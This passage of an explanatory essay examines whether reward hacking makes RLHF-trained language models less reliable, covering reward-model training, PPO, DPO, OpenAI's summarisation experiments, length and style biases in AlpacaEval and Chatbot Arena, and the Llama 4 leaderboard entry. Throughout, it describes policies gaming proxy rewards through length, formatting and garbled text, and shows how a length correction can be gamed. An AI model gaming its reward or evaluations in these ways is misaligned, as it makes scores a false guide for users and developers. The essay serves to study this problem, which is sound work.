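# Whether reward hacking makes RLHF-trained models less reliable, and how the loss is measured

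## How RLHF works, what reward hacking is, and what reliability means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Nobody can grade every answer a model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and then train the language model to score well with the reward model. OpenAI used this method in 2022 to turn GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, training can steer the language model towards answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. This is a plausible reason to trust RLHF-trained models less. But RLHF also improves models in fairly obvious ways, and the balance between these gains and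 the harm from reward hacking depends a good deal on what one measures and which baseline one uses.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used about 13,000 prompts.

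The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model ties these numbers to human choices:

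$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean an even chance. A gap of 1 means that people should choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small, where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

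$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the scale has no natural zero.

OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. Both rates are close to the 72.6% rate at which the contractors agreed with each other. However, these averages don't show where the errors are, which matters more for reward hacking than how many there are.

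### PPO, best-of-n and DPO

With a reward model in hand, developers can let the language model (in this role, the "policy") write answers to new prompts and adjust it towards the ones that score well. They do not maximise the bare score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a penalised reward, and OpenAI kept it for InstructGPT:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

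The fraction compares how likely the policy is to write the answer with how likely the supervised model is. If the policy is ten times as likely to write it, the answer loses 2.3β points. The logarithm of the fraction, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy.

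The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round, the policy writes answers, and PPO makes the ones that did better than expected more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes clipping as the method's distinctive feature. Once an update has changed a probability by more than a set proportion, say 20%, pushing it further no longer improves the objective. This keeps each update small, but many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started, so RLHF also needs the KL penalty.

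Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and returns the one with the highest reward-model score, without training the policy. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-64 outperformed the reinforcement-learning version of WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL divergence, which measures how far the method shifts the output distribution from the original policy's, is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 3.6 nats for n = 100.

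Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact form,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the policy itself: $r(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt that term cancels. Developers can therefore put the expression straight into the reward-model loss and train the policy on the human comparisons directly:

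$$\text{loss}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Reward hacking can also occur in methods without a separate reward model, because the policy itself contains an implicit reward fitted to the same limited comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds over-optimisation in DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

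### Goodhart's law and the definitions of reward hacking

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them as instruments of control. Lambert's *Over Optimization* quotes this alongside the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In RLHF the measure is the reward model's score, the proxy reward. It stands in for the true reward, which developers want but never observe directly. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation of the proxy from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised model may generalise well, but on the wrong objective. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes a run in which training reward keeps climbing and everything seems healthy, while scores on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

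In the strict sense, reward hacking means that the proxy reward rises while the true reward falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses this sense when it describes over-optimisation as a regime where more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. In the loose sense, the proxy reward only has to rise without a real gain. Wang, Tian and colleagues lean towards this sense in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), where a model hacks its reward by "degrading or bypassing" the intended objective. Suppose a model learns to add headings and a confident closing paragraph to every answer, and the reward model's scores go up. If the content is only as accurate as before, this is reward hacking in the loose sense but not the strict one. It still does some damage, because a higher score no longer indicates a better answer.

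Researchers apply the strict definition by comparing the direction of two scores. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) did this for small, GPT-2-scale models, using an AI judge's score as a stand-in for true quality. If the proxy rose and the judge's score fell between two checkpoints, he counted reward hacking; if both fell, he counted a separate fault, optimisation collapse. Under PPO with no KL penalty, 37 of 256 comparisons on individual prompts (14.45%) counted as hacking. In 3 of his 12 settings, hacking appeared on individual prompts but not in the averages. The rates call for some caution because any dip in the judge's one-to-ten rating counted as a fall, and some dips must be noise. But separating hacking from collapse is useful because a model can get worse without reward hacking.

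### How good a proxy would have to be

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines when a proxy reward is safe to maximise. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies where one scores higher than the other on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

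Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at one point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two plans, provided the robot follows a fixed plan. That guarantee fails if the robot can act at random. Deciding with a coin toss each day whether to clean the attic earns an average of half a point from both the proxy and the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every day earns nothing from the proxy and a full point from the owner. A language model samples its answers at random, so it resembles the robot that tosses a coin.

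Under the general theorem, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant, which makes the proxy useless. This is because a policy's expected reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions do not increase in the same direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that already score well on the proxy does not help. By the same reasoning, a KL limit would not help either, because the policy can still change in every direction within a fixed distance of the starting model.

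This result is limited, since unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". A wrongly ranked pair of policies does no harm if training never comes near either one.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the supervised model, because optimising a reward unrelated to the goal would not be considered hacking. Reward hacking then occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of the base policy. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, average speed is the proxy for short journey times, and the two correlate among ordinary drivers. Self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed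 learned to block the motorway on-ramps, which sped up the traffic already on the motorway and left the other cars waiting indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this definition is less strict than the one from Skalse and colleagues.

### A rare flaw that wins most of the time

A small calculation shows how optimisation turns a possible error into an actual one. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a flaw, such as an invented reference, and the reward model scores every answer with the flaw above every answer without it.

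The developers test the reward model on pairs of answers. Since 1% of answers contain the flaw, about 2% of pairs do (1 − 0.99²), so the flaw can lower the reward model's accuracy by at most two points. Nobody would notice a drop that small in a model like OpenAI's, which already fell about 27 points short of perfect accuracy.

Then the developers use the same reward model for best-of-n sampling. A flawed answer wins whenever at least one of the n samples contains the flaw. Since 1% of individual answers contain it, users see a flawed answer about 4% of the time with n = 4, 15% with n = 16, and 63% with n = 100 (1 − 0.99^100). At n = 100, the KL divergence from the starting model is at most 3.6 nats, so a KL budget of 4 nats would not have prevented this.

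The same thing can happen in training. In the exact solution to the penalised objective, a flaw that earns b extra points multiplies the odds of a flawed answer by $e^{b/\beta}$. Raising the share of flawed answers from 1% to 63% takes a bonus of about 5.1β. If β is 0.05, that is roughly a quarter of a point, which in the Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to people choosing the flawed answer 56% of the time. So when β is small, a small bonus can make a rare flaw common. PPO may not reach the exact solution, and the best-of-100 figure assumes that a flawed answer outscores every answer without the flaw. With a milder error, other differences between answers would more often determine which one is selected.

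### What reliability means

Whether reward hacking makes a model less reliable depends on which of its properties one wants to rely on. Four properties are worth distinguishing, because researchers can measure each of them and they do not always change together.

The simplest measure of reliability is whether the answers are correct. Researchers count correct answers to questions with known solutions, or check how often a summary contains claims that its source does not. Ouyang and colleagues did both for InstructGPT. They note that they could measure only truthfulness, since measuring honesty would require knowing what the model "believes".

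Reliability also depends on whether scores and approvals still indicate correctness. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and an evaluator approves every right answer and 20% of the wrong ones, the evaluator approves 68% of the answers, and 88% of those are right. Suppose training leaves accuracy at 60% but makes the wrong answers more convincing, raising the evaluator's false positive rate from 20% to 50%. The evaluator then approves 80% of the answers, but only 75% of those are right, so approval is a worse guide to which answers users should believe.

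Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives many answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be right. A model can lose calibration without losing accuracy, and a user who relies on its stated confidence to decide what to double-check will then check the wrong things.

Finally, a model's behaviour in tests has to carry over to real use. Lambert stresses that the contractors who compare answers are themselves a stand-in for the people who will use the product. Test questions can also differ from real ones. Public test sets concentrate on question answering and classification, but Ouyang and colleagues found that these made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Wang and colleagues warn that a shortcut that looks harmless in a controlled test can grow into a serious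 failure on complex real tasks. Rewards that come from software tests instead of human comparisons have the same problem in another form.

### The argument, and the main reply to it

Put as plainly as possible, the case that reward hacking erodes reliability runs as follows.

1. The reward model scores some answers higher than they deserve.
2. Optimisation makes high-scoring answers more common, and the overrated ones along with them.
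3. If optimisation goes far enough, overrated answers account for more and more of the rise in score, and true quality stalls or falls.
4. The reward model learned from human judgements, so people tend to overrate the same answers, and ordinary evaluation does not catch them.
5. So a model that has gone through RLHF makes more errors, or errors that are harder to spot, than its scores and approvals suggest.

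Premise 1 is hard to dispute for a reward model that is right about 72% of the time, and premise 2 is nearly a matter of arithmetic. The argument depends mainly on premises 3 and 4, which are empirical. Premise 3 depends on how far developers actually optimize against the reward model, and premise 4 depends on whether people and reward models share blind spots. If they do not, human evaluators will notice the hack, and the developers can stop the run or fix the reward.

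The main counterargument is that RLHF usually makes a model better overall. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem is the strongest general reason to worry about reward hacking, also say that developers had so far usually been able to avoid it in practice.

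These results are real, but not all of them bear on the argument. The comparisons with GPT-3 measure the combined effect of the demonstrations and RLHF, since GPT-3 had neither. Comparing InstructGPT with the supervised model is a fairer test of the optimisation step, and judges still preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time. But the reward model had learned the preferences of the same kind of people, so if premise 4 holds, a win rate is the measure least likely to reveal the problem. The fall in made-up claims is better evidence because contractors had to look for that specific fault, though it too comes from the comparison with GPT-3.

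InstructGPT's scores fell during RLHF on several public tests of reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced the losses by mixing some of the original text-prediction training back in. That remedy suggests the model had been forgetting old skills rather than exploiting a flaw in the reward. The model became less reliable on these tests, but no one has shown that reward hacking was the cause.

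### A loss compared with what?

The reply and the argument can both be right because they use different baselines. For example, a supervised model might start RLHF with a true quality of 50, climb to 65 halfway through training, and slip to 58 by the end, when the reward model's score, converted to the same scale, predicts 80. The final model would be 8 points better than the supervised model, 7 points worse than at its best point in training, and 22 points below the reward model's prediction.

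Each baseline suits a different decision. Someone deciding whether to use RLHF at all should compare the trained model with the model before RLHF, which is the threshold in Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Someone deciding when to stop training needs the best point of the run, and the strict definition of over-optimisation describes what happens after that point. The gap between prediction and result matters to anyone who has only the reward model's score, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses it as one of its measures of over-optimisation.

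In their RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. On this measure, the supervised model scored 16.37, and training on the smaller reward model without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. With the usual KL penalty at its best setting the score was 16.81, and with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence it was 16.94. The KL-penalised model was therefore 0.44 points better than its starting point but 0.13 points short of the best result in the experiment. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a model on the larger reward model for comparison, because they found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

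## OpenAI's summarisation experiment of 2020 and the effect of length

Two years before InstructGPT, OpenAI tried RLHF on the narrower task of summarising Reddit posts, and paid people to judge the results when training went too far. Stiennon and colleagues chose posts whose writers had added their own summary of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries and trained language models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters against reward models of the same sizes.

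### Win rates under moderate and extreme training

The experiment's main measure was the win rate, which is how often labellers preferred a model's summary to the reference, a summary written by the original poster. A win rate of 50% means that labellers like the model's summaries as much as the references. The 1.3B model reached 61% after RLHF, while a supervised model ten times its size reached 43%. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these figures imply that the small model would beat the large one in about 67% of direct comparisons.

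Labellers also rated summaries from one to seven for accuracy, coverage, coherence and overall quality, because a win rate doesn't show why people prefer one summary to another. The RLHF models did better than the supervised models on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Labellers gave the 6.7B RLHF model a seven for overall quality 45% of the time, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. So this amount of training improved the summaries, including their accuracy.

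To test how far optimisation could improve summaries, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an earlier version of their reward model at a range of KL penalties. They had set the reward model's scale so that reference summaries averaged zero, which let them use the Bradley–Terry formula to convert a policy's score into a predicted win rate. Labellers then supplied the actual win rates. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell below the prediction, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with human preference. This is over-optimisation in the strict sense. Later experiments replaced the human judges with a large reward model so that researchers could fit curves to the decline.

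Stiennon and colleagues describe the summaries from the far end of the curve as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, though they still convey the rough gist. For a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of posts about a broken fridge and inquisitive members of the public end in much the same way, with a misspelt plea for help.

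Another test suggests where the pleas came from. The researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The 1.3B reward model scored the original summary above the altered one only 34% of the time, compared with 75% for the 6.7B model. About two thirds of the posts in the dataset were about relationships, and many asked for advice, so the smaller model had probably learned to treat a request for help as a sign of a good summary.

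The policy that wrote the garbled summaries had moved about 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 18 nats for the 1.3B model and 14 nats for the 6.7B model in the main results. The researchers therefore had to move the policy more than ten times further than usual to get summaries this bad. The experiment supports the premise that true quality falls if optimisation goes far enough. But it counts against the premise that people overrate the same answers as the reward model does, because the labellers saw that the summaries were bad. They were well placed to notice, since they could read the short posts in full and the researchers trained them and monitored their work.

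### How often a metric agrees with people

Besides measuring the model's win rates, Stiennon and colleagues tested the metrics by checking how often each one gave the higher score to the summary a labeller preferred. One metric was ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference. Both summaries in each comparison came from the same model, so a metric could not do well just by favouring the better model's summaries.

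| Agreement with a labeller | Summaries from the 6.7B supervised model | Summaries from the 6.7B RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Choosing the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |

On the RLHF model's summaries, ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell from about 57% to 50%, which is no better than chance. The reward model still agreed with labellers 62% of the time, even though the RLHF model had been trained to raise the reward model's score.

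Both figures need cautious interpretation, because the reward model's agreement also fell by about seven points, and the labellers' agreement with each other fell by about ten, with a standard error of six points. This is probably because the RLHF model's summaries were closer to each other in quality, which made every comparison harder. Nobody had trained this model on ROUGE, so the fall to 50% isn't a case of reward hacking. ROUGE could detect some of the differences between mediocre summaries but none of those between good ones. In a separate test, Stiennon and colleagues optimised ROUGE using best-of-n sampling with up to 2,048 samples. Human preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they optimised their reward models in the same way.

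### How much of the gain was length

The RLHF models wrote longer summaries than the references, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect of length by fitting a logistic regression to the human comparisons, using the policies that wrote the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths to predict the labeller's choice. They then used the regression to predict the results for summaries of equal length. The RLHF models' win rates against the references fell by about 5 points, which still left the 6.7B model at around 65%. Length accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

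The reward model gave more weight to length than people did. Labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labellers compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. When the edit made the summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures for edits that shortened the summary, with people choosing the edited version 76.2% of the time and the reward model 66.0%. For edits that lengthened it, the figures were 88.6% and 89.2%. People were therefore about 12 points less likely to choose an improvement if it shortened the text, and the reward model about 23 points less likely. Some of the human difference may be justified, since cutting words may improve a summary less than adding missing facts. But the reward model's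 difference was roughly twice as large, and a policy can exploit that extra preference for length without writing summaries that people like more.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, asked how much of PPO's improvement comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions and answers, ranked by website users' votes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was told to write a better and a worse answer, so no person chose between them.

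The researchers sorted the answers into groups by length, each 20 tokens wide, and compared the reward before and after PPO within each group. Suppose that 100-token answers score 0 and 200-token answers score 1, both before and after training. If training only moves the model from 100 tokens to 200, its reward rises by one point but the reward within each group stays the same, so length explains the whole gain. Any improvement within the groups has to come from something other than length.

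| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the supervised model: ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the supervised model: PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over the supervised model: longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

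The 2% for WebGPT is less exact than it looks because the answers more than doubled in length during training, so few groups contained answers from both before and after. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length was still only 15%.

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues threw away the learned reward model and gave PPO this reward:

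$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

An answer earns the full point if its length is the target $L$, and loses credit in proportion to how far its length is from $L$. The formula doesn't depend on the question or on whether the answer is right. Yet the models trained on it did about as well as those trained on the learned rewards, with win rates within two points in all three settings.

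These win rates come from simulated annotators, a set of prompted OpenAI models that may favour length, so the experiment can't show what people would have preferred. But the annotators didn't judge by length alone. On WebGPT, the longest of eight samples from the supervised model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented padding such as repetition, so the model had to learn to write more descriptively. Training for length may therefore have brought some real improvement.

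Singhal and colleagues trace the problem to the reward models. In the WebGPT data, people chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. The model learned little from most comparisons, and its confident predictions mostly followed length, even when people had preferred the shorter answer. When the researchers balanced the data so that people preferred longer and shorter answers equally often, the model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

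Balancing worked better on Stack. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but its correlation with length almost disappeared. The policy trained against it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the ordinary PPO model, and won 57% of comparisons between the two. Removing the preference for length therefore improved the answers here. On RLCD, however, the model trained on balanced data lost to ordinary PPO.

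### Length-controlled win rates

The same bias affects the tests that developers use to compare finished models. AlpacaEval, a widely used one, has a version of GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Its designers had left length uncontrolled because the human judges in their data showed a similar bias. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models proved able to exploit the bias far more than they probably could with human judges.

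Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily a model's win rate changes when it is told to give longer or shorter answers. GPT-4 Turbo, compared with its own ordinary answers, wins 50% of the time by definition. When they told the same model to answer in as much detail as possible, its win rate rose to 64.3%, and when they told it to be concise, it fell to 22.9%.

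Their correction is a fuller version of the one Stiennon and colleagues used. It starts by fitting this formula to the judge's past decisions:

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta / s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term is the overall difference in quality between the model and the baseline. In the length term, Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's preference for length with this pair of models. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length-controlled win rate is the average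 of the probabilities for each instruction, recalculated with the length term set to zero.

For example, suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons with answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.6. Ignoring the instruction term, a 60% win rate means the terms inside the brackets add up to 0.41. The length term is 0.46 (0.6 × tanh 1), so the model term must be about −0.05. Removing the length term therefore lowers the win rate from 60% to about 49%.

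After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. On the leaderboard, an open model that combined DPO with best-of-16 sampling fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. Dubois and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with open models having exploited the length bias, but nobody retrained those models without the bias to see what would change.

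The correction can be gamed too. If a developer cuts a model's weak answers to a few characters and leaves its strong ones unchanged, the model loses only when its answers are short. The regression then attributes the losses to length and predicts a much better result at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this on GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the size of φ brought it down to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

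Controlling for length also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The Arena is a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The corrected test therefore predicts human votes better, but votes don't measure accuracy, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the Arena's visitors may pay more attention to surface features than to facts.

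### Style control on the Arena

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* describes the model's distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks, and adds that the rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused slightly too many requests. In August, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, introduced a correction for style.

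The Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, by giving each model the number that best explains its wins and losses. Style control adds further terms for differences between the two answers:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \dots + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

Here the β values are the models' scores, and each $z$ measures a difference in length or in the number of headings, bold phrases or lists. The difference in length is divided by the combined length of the two answers, so a gap of 20 tokens counts as only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The regression estimates the βs and γs together from the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the γ for length accounts for that advantage and the βs exclude it. The leaderboard then ranks the models by β alone.

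With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length had a much larger effect than formatting. Li and colleagues caution that the analysis is observational. On a reasoning question, for instance, working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right, and the regression would attribute some of that real advantage to length.

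### The Llama 4 entry

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and its announcement gave an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. That put the model second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software developer Simon Willison reported the ranking and then had to add a correction. He explained in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that he had missed that the model on the leaderboard wasn't the one Meta had released.

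LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons and said that Meta should have made clearer that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers in these comparisons were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version of Maverick ranked 32nd. Despite its title, heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental.

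The drop from 2nd to 32nd may not be entirely the effect of style, because the two versions may have differed in other ways, and heise says it is unclear how much difference the customisation made. Visitors did prefer the experimental model's answers, but the score did not measure how often those answers were right, and it belonged to a model that developers could not download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users quickly noticed that the released version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard entry. LMArena changed its policies afterwards.

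The Arena's researchers have since controlled for more features. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of an answer, after noticing that recent models seemed more expressive than older ones. The list could keep growing, since each correction covers only the features someone has thought to count. A preference for answers that agree with the user, for example, is harder to correct for because agreement is much harder to count than headings.

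Liu (2026) applied logistic regression to 140,000 Arena votes to examine whether the leaderboard is "just a style test". *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) reviews earlier findings that automated judges often favour pleasing answers over factual substance, and that training on superficial style can weaken a model's safety guardrails. One of its sources, *Style Outweighs Substance*, found no correlation between the preferences of language-model judges and more concrete measures of alignment.

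### When a preference for length becomes a hack

People can have good reasons to prefer a longer answer, since it may cover more of the question or explain a step that a shorter one skips. OpenAI told its labellers to value a faithful and clear summary above a concise one, so a policy that used its full allowance of 48 tokens was doing what the researchers wanted. The 5 points that disappear after controlling for length therefore can't all be counted as reward hacking, because some of them probably reflect better coverage, which the regression can't separate from padding.

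Showing that length is a hack requires evidence that the reward model favours length more than people do, and that the policy exploits this without giving better answers. Stiennon and colleagues' edited summaries provide good evidence of the first. Their results at 250 nats are clear proof of hacking, though the garbled text there had many faults besides length. Their main models wrote somewhat longer summaries, but the quality really did improve, and human ratings of accuracy rose too.

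Singhal and colleagues come closer to showing reward hacking in ordinary training. In the WebGPT experiment, nearly all the extra reward came from length, which fits the loose definition of reward hacking. The balanced Stack model is stronger evidence because it shows that shorter, better answers were possible and that the usual reward model had led training away from them. However, language models judged the answers, and nobody checked whether the longer ones contained more errors.

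Li and colleagues hope to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which would show how much voters favour these features for their own sake. Testing whether the longer answers are also less reliable would require checking them for errors.

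## Experiments that replace people with a large reward model

In OpenAI's summarisation experiment, the labellers' quality ratings fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Fitting a formula to the quality curve takes many human judgements, which are expensive, and measuring how the curve changes with a larger reward model or more data takes even more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore replaced the labellers with a large "gold" reward model.

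This arrangement also makes it easier to find the cause of a loss. The gold model labels all the comparisons used to train the smaller proxy reward models, and later scores the answers produced by optimizing against them. Because the same model does both, if a proxy's score rises while the gold score falls, the proxy must have predicted the gold score inaccurately.

### A gold judge and its proxies

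Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's prompts and methods. Their gold judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on its contractors' rankings. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers kept 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the other 90,000. They also tried two smaller proxies but dropped both for doing hardly better than chance.

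They then optimised a supervised model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. They also shifted all the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of one.

Three quantities describe how a run turns out. The proxy–gold gap is how far the gold judge's score falls short of the score the proxy predicted. The peak gold reward is the largest real improvement that optimising against the proxy can produce. The KL divergence at the peak is how far the policy can move from its starting point before further optimisation lowers the gold reward.

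The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts, and scores on individual prompts are much more erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from ten samples, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred samples, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer with a gold score of 0.55.

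### Two formulas for the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows a simple curve if one plots it against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning (RL) need different formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

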